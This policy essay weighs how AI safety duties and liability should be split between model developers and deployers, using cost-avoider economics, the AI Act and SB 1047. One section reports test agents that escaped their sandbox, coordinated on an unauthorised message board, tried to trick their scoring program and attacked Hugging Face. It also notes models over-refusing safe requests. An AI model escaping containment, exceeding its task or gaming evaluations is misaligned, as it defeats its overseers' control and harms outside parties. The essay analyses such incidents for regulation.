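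John Wentworth applied similar reasoning to AI in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023), an internet forum post. He argued that some users of any popular product will be careless, so only its designer can prevent their mistakes in bulk. In his example, pilots kept retracting the landing gear on approach because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. Adding a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever solved the problem. Wentworth also wanted AI companies to be liable for deliberate misuse, such as deepfakes. One reader objected that a malicious user can avoid the harm with no effort by not causing it, while a designer has to anticipate an opponent who adapts. This objection is a good one when courts can find the user and make him pay, but it is weaker when the user is anonymous. Another reader pointed out that placing strict liability on any single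 party removes the others' incentive to take precautions.

### One-sided and two-sided care

The seriousness of that last problem depends on who can affect the harm. Only the developer can protect a hosted model's weights from thieves, and only the hospital can stop its staff from leaving printed notes in a corridor. Economists call such cases unilateral. If the party in control spends c(x) on a level of care x, and expected harm at that level is d(x), the best level for society minimizes c(x) + d(x). At that level, another dollar of care would prevent one dollar of harm. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998) shows that a party liable for all the harm will choose this level on its own, because it pays both the cost of care and the cost of the harm.

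In other cases either party could prevent the harm alone, and only one needs to. For example, a software firm could remove patients' names from transcripts before sending them to the developer, or the developer could delete the names on arrival. Schäfer and Schönenberger reserve the term "cheapest cost avoider" for these cases. Placing the whole cost on the party with the cheaper precaution works well here because the other party doesn't need to take care too.

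Preventing many AI errors takes care from both the developer and the deployer. The sum to minimise is c(x) + c(y) + d(x,y), where x is one party's care and y the other's, and the value of each party's care depends on what the other does. Schäfer and Schönenberger model an injurer and a victim, but the same reasoning applies to two companies that jointly endanger someone else. If the developer pays for every error in a hospital's notes, the hospital saves no money by checking them, though it may still do so for professional reasons. If the hospital pays for every error, the developer gains no money by improving the model unless its customers can pay more for a better one.

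Splitting the bill in fixed shares doesn't solve this. Suppose the developer and the hospital each pay for half of any harm, and a $60 check by the hospital would prevent $100 of harm. The hospital would save only $50, so it skips the check. The developer has the same reason to skip worthwhile tests.

A required standard of care for one party does work, at least in theory. If a court excuses a developer that has tested its model properly, the developer will test it to escape liability. The hospital then bears the remaining losses, so it has a reason to check the notes. The court could also do the reverse and hold the developer liable unless the hospital was careless. (Game-theoretic models of AI supply chains cover such reactions in more detail.) Either way, the court has to know how much testing or checking is enough, which is the judgement Calabresi and Hirschoff hoped courts could avoid.

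A standard of care also leaves companies free to do too much of something dangerous. Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity worth 100 to the person doing it. Proper precautions cost 80, and even with them the activity causes harm of 30. Society loses 10, but a person who has met the standard doesn't pay for the harm and gains 20. Similarly, an AI company that tested its product adequately could profit from selling it for uses better left to people.

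### A thousand deployments

The cheapest arrangement depends on where the harm falls. Suppose 1,000 organisations each deploy a product built on the same foundation model. A hundred of these deployments are risky, with expected harm of $80,000 each, or $8 million altogether. The other 900 have expected harm of about $2,200 each, or $2 million altogether. The developer can spend $2 million on an upstream fix that removes 60 percent of the harm in every deployment. Each deployer can spend $5,000 on a local fix that removes 80 percent of the harm in its own deployment. If both fixes are in place, the upstream fix removes 60 percent of the harm that remains after the local fix.

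The upstream fix prevents $6 million of harm and costs $2 million, for a net gain of $4 million. Local fixes at every deployment prevent $8 million of harm but cost $5 million, so they gain only $3 million. Most of that money is wasted on deployments with about $2,200 at stake, where a $5,000 fix prevents less than $1,800 of harm. Local fixes at just the 100 risky deployments cost $500,000 and prevent $6.4 million of harm, for a net gain of $5.9 million. Adding the upstream fix would prevent $2.16 million of the remaining $3.6 million of harm for another $2 million, raising the net gain to $6.06 million.

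If the same $10 million of harm were spread evenly, each deployment would account for $10,000. The upstream fix would still gain $4 million, but a local fix would prevent $8,000 of harm at any deployment, so no small group of deployments would be especially worth fixing.

| Precaution | Cost | Net gain if 100 deployments are risky | Net gain if harm is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream fix alone | $2 million | $4 million | $4 million |
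| Local fixes at all 1,000 | $5 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Local fixes at 100 | $0.5 million | $5.9 million | $0.3 million |
| Local fixes at 100 and the upstream fix | $2.5 million | $6.06 million | $3.82 million |

When harm is spread evenly, the upstream fix alone is best. It leaves only $4,000 of harm per deployment, which is less than the $5,000 cost of a local fix. Total harm and the fixes' costs and effectiveness are the same in both versions, so a regulator that knew only those figures could not tell which version it faced.

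Without bargaining, the gain in this example would depend on who was liable. If the developer had to pay for all the harm in the first version, it would make the upstream fix and the deployers would do nothing, for a gain of $4 million. If each deployer had to pay for its own harm, the 100 risky ones would make local fixes, the other 900 wouldn't, and the gain would be $5.9 million. To get the remaining $160,000 of possible gain, the deployers would also have to pay for the $2 million upstream fix together. The fix would be worth $9,600 to each risky deployer and about $1,330 to each of the others. If more than 120 of the 900 refused to contribute, the rest would not be willing to cover its cost.

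Two assumptions favour the combined arrangement. The first is that the upstream fix would remove 60 percent of the remaining harm. The fixes might catch many of the same errors, and if the upstream fix removed only 55 percent, adding it would lose money. The second is that finding the risky deployments costs nothing. If it required assessing all 1,000 deployments at more than about $2,000 each, the upstream fix alone would be the better choice.

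### Unknown and changing costs

Lawmakers seldom have such figures. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of an AI system that generates plausible but false medical information, which a user then relies on. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about medical claims, the deployer could have added warnings or other safeguards, the platform that carried the answer could have labelled or filtered it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which precaution was cheapest or most effective. Some of the costs would not appear in any company's accounts. For example, a more cautious model may also refuse harmless questions, and the people left without a useful answer have no part in the lawsuit.

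Curl and Rozenshtein nevertheless consider the test a useful starting point. They suggest that developers and deployers may be best placed to invest in preventing unpredictable failures such as invented facts, and they lean towards the user for deliberate misuse. This narrows the choice for misuse, but for unpredictable failures it leaves open how developers and deployers should share the burden, the question that divided the negotiators in Brussels.

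Posner considered Calabresi's book a classic, but he similarly objected that Calabresi had condemned negligence law without studying how it worked, and had only a vague plan for using statistics to find the cheapest avoiders. He added that later research supported the view that negligence law reduces accidents. Calabresi had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that lawmakers would rarely change anything if they waited for adequate proof. That is a fair defence of acting on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't help lawmakers choose between a developer and a hospital when nobody has measured what either could prevent.

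Other critics reject the aim itself. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman argues in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (2005) that Calabresi changed the subject of accident law. Courts had asked whether one person should compensate another, while Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents in general and treated their costs as what mattered about them. One could equally say that the law should respond to wrongs or violated rights. A patient whose records a company carelessly exposed may have a claim against that company even if her hospital could have prevented the leak more cheaply.

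Mario Rizzo objected that costs change. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of his 1980 article *Law Amid Flux*, reports his conclusion that efficiency is an impossible goal for accident law in a world of uncertain technological change. For that reason, he preferred strict liability to negligence. His conclusion is too sweeping, because a court can sometimes see that only one party had a cheap precaution. But AI changes quickly enough for his point to matter in practice. Suppose a new version of the model halves the harm in each of the 1,000 deployments. Local fixes at the 100 risky ones would still save many times what they cost. The upstream fix would now prevent only another $1.08 million of harm and would still cost $2 million. A developer liable for the harm could work this out and drop the fix, whereas a law requiring that specific fix would make the developer keep spending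 the money until the law was amended.

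## The case for placing duties on upstream developers

People who want upstream developers to bear the main duties usually argue from facts that are easier to establish than costs, such as who holds the training data and how many products share a model. Their arguments support different duties, so they are worth considering separately.

### Exclusive access

Only the developer has the training data, the record of how training went and the full design of the built-in safeguards. The signatories of the 2023 open letters relied heavily on this point. Suppose the hospital's note-taking assistant occasionally records a drug allergy that a patient doesn't have. The doctors can see the mistake but can't tell what caused it. The model may have learned this from badly kept records in its training data, or from a later stage of training that rewarded answers that looked complete. The developer can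 search the data, test copies of the model saved earlier in training, and retrain the model, and nobody else can do any of this if the model is hosted.

The hospital would never notice some other faults. A model may repeat a stranger's personal details in response to a request phrased in a way that no doctor is likely to use. The developer can look for such faults because it knows what the data contain. It also knows which attacks got past its safeguards in testing, and it has a good reason not to publish the list. Teichmann adds that developers can foresee some misuse without knowing anything about their customers, such as attempts to write malware or design a chemical weapon with the model.

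These arguments make a convincing case that developers must have some safety duties. Some checks are impossible without the data or the model, so they may never happen unless the law requires developers to do them. But this doesn't justify giving developers every duty, because only the hospital knows its patients, its staff and what happened after a doctor signed a note. Teichmann bases upstream duties partly on the developer's control of the model, and by the same principle gives the deployer the duty to have a person supervise the system in use, since the developer cannot ensure that this happens.

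The developer's exclusive access is also partly a choice. A law can require the developer to describe its data to customers or admit outside auditors, as Stanford researchers proposed in 2023. The developer would still have to retrain a faulty model, but others could also judge whether it was faulty.

### What deployers can test

The signatories also doubted that deployers had the skill to manage a model's risks. In the general letter, which Marcus reprinted in part, they listed poor robustness and a lack of explainability among the risks that deployers, especially small firms, "can't possibly manage technically". A typical hospital employs nobody who knows how to attack a language model, and it would be wasteful for thousands of hospitals to each hire someone to examine the same model.

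*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) makes a more careful version of this argument. The profile is a voluntary guide from the University of California, Berkeley, mainly for companies that train the largest models, and it supplements the general AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. Its central rule is that an organisation should take on a safety task if it has enough information or capability to do something useful, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. The rule also covers organisations that have the opportunity to develop the capability, so a company can't avoid a task by choosing not to hire people who could do it.

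By this rule, developers should run the tests that require direct access to the training data or the model, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. They should also identify foreseeable misuse, take precautions against it and give customers the information they need. Before release, they should consider which tools a customer might connect to the model, since a model that can run code or send email can do more damage than one that only writes text. The profile calls developers "uniquely positioned" to anticipate and manage such risks.

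Deployers and firms that build products on the model should assess the risks of their own application, ask for any information they lack, and report serious flaws to the developer. A firm that substantially fine-tunes a model should also consider following the guidance for developers, because fine-tuning often gives a model new capabilities. Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley expect minimal costs for downstream firms, since the most expensive parts of the guidance generally don't apply to them.

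Deployers are often well equipped to test how a product performs in their own setting, but badly equipped to test for general hazards. A large bank may employ more machine-learning engineers than a start-up that trains its own small model. Even an ordinary hospital can test an AI assistant that writes medical notes by taking 500 recorded consultations, with the patients' consent, and comparing the assistant's notes with a doctor's. The hospital doesn't need access to the model's parameters to do this, and the developer could not do it as well because it lacks the recordings. But the hospital could not find out whether the same model would help a stranger attack a power station.

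In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, the Berkeley team called on governments to make safety standards mandatory for foundation-model developers. The profile's central rule, which assigns responsibility to the more capable company, would need tightening first. Two companies can each believe that the other is more capable. This does little harm in voluntary guidance, but it would make it hard for a regulator to fine either of them. A law would have to name the party responsible for each task, as the profile's examples begin to do.

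### One repair for many products

If a model has a flaw, every product built on it may have it too. The developer could correct the model once, instead of leaving a thousand software firms to each discover the flaw and write a filter to catch it, which some would do badly. One reader of Marcus's article compared this to "shift left", the practice in computer security of fixing a problem at its source because repairs cost more later.

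Shared flaws can also cause failures in many important settings at once. Barrett and colleagues list these "correlated" failures among the ways a foundation model could cause severe harm. Suppose the hospital's assistant tends to drop the word "not" when it transcribes a certain accent, and the local pharmacy checks prescriptions with software built on the same model. The pharmacy's software may misread the same phrase. Two checks that look independent would then fail together, and the two organisations may not know that they share a model.

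A single repair to a model works best when the behaviour is unwelcome everywhere, as when the model repeats personal data from its training set. Many errors come from behaviour that other products need. A developer could reduce false diagnoses in clinical notes by training its model never to mention a condition that a doctor hasn't confirmed, but that would ruin another company's product for helping doctors think of conditions they may have missed. The firm that makes the note-taking assistant can add the restriction to its own product without harming anyone else's.

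One upstream repair can also create work for many deployers. When the developer changes the model, a careful hospital will want to check that its assistant still works. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, the upstream fix alone gained $4 million. Retesting at $1,000 per deployer would reduce that to $3 million, no more than the gain from local fixes at all 1,000, assuming the price of those fixes already includes testing. The repair also reaches every product only if the developer hosts the model or its customers install the new version.

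A developer can only repair a flaw it knows about. A hospital may blame one strange transcribed note on a noisy room, but a developer that receives 50 similar reports can see a pattern. So anyone who favours upstream duties because one repair can serve everyone should also want deployers to have a duty to report problems.

### Contracts that pass the risk on

Stanford researchers argued in 2023 that developers often have the power to dictate contracts. If so, a law that leaves developers out would also let them use those contracts to avoid paying for errors. Suppose the law makes the hospital responsible for errors in its notes and does not mention the developer. The developer's standard terms exclude any promise of accuracy, limit its liability to the fees paid, and allow it to change the model at any time. The software firm is too small to negotiate, so it accepts these terms and writes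 similar ones into its contract with the hospital. The hospital then pays for errors it can do little to reduce, and the developer loses nothing by leaving the model as it is.

A hospital in this position is unlikely to bargain for a better model. A preventive duty helps because the developer owes it to the regulator, so no customer can waive it by contract. The AI Act partly does this by requiring developers to give integrators specified information. Teichmann points out that integrators need this documentation to be complete and accurate because they base their own risk assessments on it.

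Deployers must use a high-risk product according to its provider's instructions. Teichmann regards this duty as a way to pass safety information down the chain, but it can also let providers shift blame to deployers. A cautious provider could write instructions so narrow that ordinary use breaks them, for example by requiring a doctor to replay the whole recording before signing each note. Most doctors wouldn't do it, and the provider could then blame the hospital for every error. Regulators would need to check that instructions are realistic.

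Developers also don't always have more bargaining power than deployers. A national health service that buys for hundreds of hospitals can impose terms on a young developer, and the dominant supplier of hospital records software may be able to impose them on both. Even a developer with more power may be unable to prevent a particular error. Unequal bargaining power is a good reason to guarantee customers information and forbid some contract terms, but justifying a duty to fix the model also requires showing that the developer can fix it.

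### Harm before release

The arguments so far concern models used outside the company that developed them, but in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model helped break into another company's computers.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could accurately measure how well they could hack. It ran them in an environment it believed had no route to the open internet, but the models found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. The intrusion had reached five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity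 failures* (2026).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring program. Some reasoned that the attack went beyond their task but took part anyway.

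The investigators had access to more than a thousand transcripts, so their account of what the agents did is well supported. It does not settle whether OpenAI was careless, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the inquiry (Greenblatt, 2026, in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.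 Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. That may be a reason to regulate the whole industry and not just sue one company, but it hardly justifies leaving such tests unregulated.

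No separate deployer could have prevented the attack. OpenAI had trained the models, was running them for its own purposes and stood to gain from the results, so the principles of control, knowledge of use and benefit would all place duties on it. Because OpenAI was both developer and deployer, lawmakers can't learn from the incident how to divide duties between a developer and a separate deployer such as a hospital, but it does show that some duties have to start before a model goes on sale.

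Existing rules can easily miss this period. According to Teichmann, the AI Act's duties begin when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service, which may be too late for a model under test. California's law on the most advanced models, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But according to KQED, that duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The Berkeley profile's guidance is broader and also covers research models and models that a company never plans to offer to outsiders.

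Any organisation with a computer on the internet might be the next target, and none knows when a test is under way. Potential victims could take precautions, and Hugging Face's defences did work in the end, but California argues that the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from such experiments. On cost alone this seems right, since one company can contain and watch its own test for far less than everyone else would spend preparing for its failure.

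The incident complicates the case for upstream duties because the attack began in a test for dangerous capabilities, which advocates of these duties want developers to run. Any law that requires such tests should therefore also require developers to contain and monitor them.

The suit shows that a state can hold a developer to account without an AI-specific law. But it came four months after the attack, and its outcome may depend on records that OpenAI holds. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The fines may also be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each. The court might count misleading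 statements separately, however, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the violations. A preventive duty to keep logs and report escapes would give a regulator the information earlier, perhaps before anyone broke into another company.

### Harmless uses and smaller developers

The main objection to upstream duties is that they apply whatever people do with the model. Someone who uses it to find a recipe helps pay to make it safe for hospitals. Small developers may suffer more, because many compliance costs don't shrink with the model. Tests and paperwork costing $2 million would add 2 percent to the cost of a $100 million model and 40 percent to the cost of a $5 million one. If small developers stopped building models, customers would depend even more on the few large ones.

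Advocates reply that the law can reserve the heavier duties for the most capable models. The signatories of the general letter had in mind companies "capitalised at more than 100 million dollars". Yoshua Bengio conceded in an email to Marcus that the proposed criterion for selecting these models was imperfect and would need refining, but he thought it far better than leaving foundation models out of the law. Stanford CRFM wanted to exempt students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups. Its researchers had no firm estimate of what the duties for high-impact models would cost, but they expected the amount to be small compared with the cost of building and running the models.

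This is a good answer for small developers but a weaker one for harmless uses, because people also use the most capable models for recipes. Whether those people lose anything depends on the duty. If a developer has to guard its model against theft or contain its tests properly, someone asking for a recipe will notice nothing except perhaps a slightly higher price. But if the law makes the developer train the model to refuse questions about medicines, a parent who wants to know a safe dose of paracetamol gets a worse product.

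A limit based on size or capability also leaves gaps. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill on AI safety partly because rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right about hazards that don't require a powerful model. A small one can rank job applicants unfairly or leave an allergy out of a clinical note, and a law that covered only the largest models would give a hospital using a small one little protection. His objection is weaker against duties to contain dangerous tests, since a weak model is much less likely to break out of its developer's network and into another company's.

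## The case for placing duties on those who deploy AI

Upstream developers know the most about a model but often know little about the people who rely on it. If an AI assistant suggests ibuprofen for a sore back, that is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could be dangerous for a patient at a kidney clinic, because ibuprofen can harm kidneys that already work poorly. The developer can't tell in advance who will ask, but a clinic that deploys the assistant knows who its patients are, so it can stop the assistant from recommending painkillers or have a pharmacist check its suggestions.

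Supporters of the argument from knowledge of use would place most preventive duties on deployers and on the integrators that build products for a stated purpose, because both know how the system will be used. France, Germany and Italy relied on this argument in November 2023 when they opposed binding rules for foundation models.

How well an AI tool works can depend on where it is used. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospital use, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Only someone who could compare its predictions with patients' later outcomes could have discovered this. The maker of this specialised tool knew exactly what it was for. A company that trains a general model without knowing that anyone will use it in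 medicine has even less chance of catching such a failure.

### What the model never sees

In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor applied similar reasoning to deliberate misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks the reader into revealing a password or installing malicious software. The email might say that a project deadline is approaching and ask the reader to open a link, as emails from honest colleagues do every day. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, and the criminal doesn't need to show that page to the model that writes the email.

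A request for a phishing email looks the same as a request from a real project manager, so a developer could prevent its model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the danger was real, since models in their own small tests wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people, but they doubted that anyone could remove it by changing the model.

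They made the same point about biological weapons and disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask concern ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist doesn't need a model that lies, because true but misleading stories can do more damage than false ones. In research they cite, such stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. The propagandist could ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context himself.

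They allowed a few exceptions. For example, they wanted developers to train models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material. Another exception was copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They had also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but removed that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nude images.

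That correction suggests that how many people would miss an output is a better test than whether the model can see the context. If few would miss it, a developer can sensibly block the whole category without knowing who is asking. Blocking nude images, for example, harms legitimate users much less than blocking emails. Blocking too much is still a danger. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a benchmark on which language models sometimes refused clearly safe requests just for mentioning a sensitive subject.

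Because of these limits, Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. They would use red-teaming mainly for early warning of what attackers could soon do. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer has little reason to look for misuse it can't prevent.

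This is a convincing argument against relying only on developers, but it supports duties on deployers less than it may seem to. In the phishing example, the criminal is the one using the model, and no law will make him assess his own risks. The company that runs the email scanner may never have bought an AI product. The essay also deals mainly with misuse. It says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and accepts that studying the model makes sense when people rely too heavily on the model's medical or legal advice.

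In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it. He wrote that choosing between them takes skill and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. Since Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted exceptions, the disagreement is largely about how many there are, and there are probably more than they listed. For example, a model that refused to give detailed instructions for growing smallpox would inconvenience very few researchers and might prevent a catastrophe, even though the developer couldn't tell which users were terrorists.

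The phishing example also depends on the model writing one email and nothing else. An AI agent might research the victim, write the message, build the false login page and collect the password. A developer could train such an agent to recognise the whole scheme, because the agent would be building the malicious page itself. A careful criminal could still divide the job between several accounts or models, but that takes more effort.

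Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised some of their views. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company develops and tests a model.

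In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan don't expect safer models to be enough. They favour many kinds of defence, and alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, is only one. They want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, to become central, and call it the most neglected defence today. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want protections that don't depend on controlling who has one. That is a good reason to strengthen email scanners and hospital computer systems. But much of this work would fall to governments and to organisations that may not use AI at all, so it isn't a case for putting the main duties on deployers.

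### Risks in the finished product

The legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act gives too little weight to the fact that a model does nothing until someone builds it into a product. The Act places its heaviest model duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A product that contains such a model is subject only to some transparency duties unless it falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. Carey calls this a "blind spot", because a company could spread the harm through a product that the law treats as low-risk.

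Suppose a small firm rents a powerful model and sells a companion chatbot to teenagers, who talk to it for several hours a day. Long conversations can weaken a model's safety training, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. A developer that tests mostly short exchanges might miss this. The firm can see how long its users talk, and it can limit sessions or bring in a person when a conversation becomes alarming. If the chatbot falls outside the high-risk categories, the Act may not require the firm to do either.

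Carey also doubts the computing threshold for systemic risk, because a model below it could still cause widespread harm in critical infrastructure. By his count, only about 25 models had crossed the threshold by 2025.

Researchers have concentrated on models too. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing AI systems, cites a count in which more than 57 percent of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3 percent the full system. The count doesn't show which measures prevent more harm, since one good improvement to a model could prevent as much harm as many product checks.

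Carey goes too far when he claims that any system containing a systemically risky model necessarily carries that model's systemic risk. A crossword app that uses a powerful model only to suggest clues can do little damage. He is more careful about the remedy, warning that extra duties on downstream companies could overwhelm small firms and spread risk management across too many companies.

A narrower rule would avoid some of that cost. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that a firm should take some responsibility for managing risk when its product, such as a coding assistant, makes the underlying model significantly more capable. Such firms could test their products much as developers test models. The narrower rule would exempt the crossword app, though the paper acknowledges that regulators would struggle to find the right firms among so many.

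The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also recommends that deployers be required to assess only the risks of their own uses of AI, not systemic risks. This fits what deployers can realistically test. The essay adds that neither developers nor deployers should manage risks alone, since much of the relevant expertise lies outside both groups. For the companion chatbot, that might mean consulting child psychologists before launch.

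### The securities firm and its supplier

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used the cheapest cost avoider test to argue for leaving responsibility with the user. It was opposing the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when someone used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

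Suppose an investment adviser uses a general model to write to clients, and one letter promises a return that nobody can guarantee. Cato is probably right that the adviser can prevent this error more cheaply than the model's developer can. The adviser knows what it is selling, who will read the letter and which rules apply, and it probably already employs a compliance team to check such letters. The developer would have to prepare for every securities violation that any of its customers might commit.

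Cato's argument is weaker for individuals. It reasons that a person without legal training can buy advice about one planned transaction for less than a developer would spend guarding against every possible violation. But the developer's precautions would protect all its users. Advising a million people at $500 each would cost $500 million, and many would never realise they needed advice. A developer might prevent some of their mistakes much more cheaply, for example by having the model warn anyone who asks for help selling shares to the public.

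Cato concedes that the courts would have less work if the law named one clearly liable party, but it expects the damage to incentives to outweigh that benefit. It quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that AI providers would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for everything their systems produce. That worry is reasonable for a rule without exceptions, but the bill would have excused providers that took reasonable precautions. Cato has a better objection to a provision that treated the provider as having the state of mind an offence requires. Private fraud claims, for example, require an intent to deceive, and a developer can hardly intend to deceive investors it has never heard of.

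Securities firms are also unusually well prepared, because regulators already make them check their own conduct. Other deployers may know their business well but know little about how AI fails. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

### Moving the model downstream

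One way to help deployers is to give them more access to the model. Before most of the debate over the AI Act, the policy researcher Alex Engler (2022) proposed in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that developers selling a model for high-risk uses such as hiring, medicine, education or finance should have to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training. The company that built the final product could then take full legal responsibility for it.

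Engler's reasoning is practical. A customer with hosted access pays according to how much data it sends, which discourages it from running thousands of tests. A customer with its own copy of the model could test it as often as it liked, remove parts of it and check how it behaved inside the finished product. Regulators would also find it easier to deal with one company for each product than to divide responsibility for a failure among several.

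This could work for a large bank, but a small software firm might receive a model, and full legal responsibility for it, without the computers to run it or the skill to examine it. Every transfer would also create another copy that someone could steal or leak. Engler expected developers to resist losing control of their intellectual property. He also admitted that his plan would not address malicious uses such as deepfakes and harassment, and would probably make them slightly worse.

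The documentation that the AI Act requires roughly matches the less controversial half of his proposal. Integrators are better informed with it, but they still depend on what the developer chose to test and write down.

### Britain and California

Britain has no general AI statute and has come closer than the European Union to regulating AI by its use. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) explains that the government relies on existing laws and regulators in areas such as data protection, employment, product safety and online safety. If a recruitment tool discriminates against women, employment law applies whether the employer trained the model or rented it.

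A regulator who has watched an industry for years knows what usually goes wrong there, which is an advantage in overseeing the companies that deploy AI in it. But a regulator that oversees employers may have no power over the company that trained the model, and may see only a small share of the products in which a fault appears.

In 2026 the government began to consider regulating upstream developers as well. In September a spokesperson told Business Quarter that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be enough. The next month the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on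 frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

In November a House of Commons committee pressed for more in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. One was the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models. The committee also examined incident reporting, independent checks on safety claims and controls on how developers use models internally. Most of these gaps concern developers, and regulators of hospitals or banks could not easily fill them.

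The government has nevertheless put off a dedicated law. It wants an international agreement first and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get one (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December that a national law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). This argument is about Britain's bargaining position and doesn't imply that regulating uses is enough, so Britain's lack of an AI statute is weak evidence that the approach works.

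Governor Newsom also defended regulation by use when he vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier AI safety bill, in September 2024. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that it would also have applied to anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying such a model. Developers would have had to test their models and limit the risks they found.

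In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to focus on high-risk deployments, and that he proposed having a group of researchers suggest new safeguards, led by computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047.

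The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that lawmakers can't enforce limits on use once a dangerous model exists. He is right about someone planning a cyberattack, who won't register with a regulator, but he overstates the problem for organisations that regulators can find. A state can inspect a hospital, fine it and order it to switch off an AI assistant. Newsom's objection, in turn, makes sense for a recipe app but not for a model that can help with an attack whatever its developer sells it for.

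After the veto of SB 1047, California continued to pursue rules for developers as well as rules on how AI is used. Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific known risks in the preceding 30 days, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed the state's current law on the most advanced models. It places its duties on developers, though they are less demanding than those in SB 1047.

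### What hosts know about use

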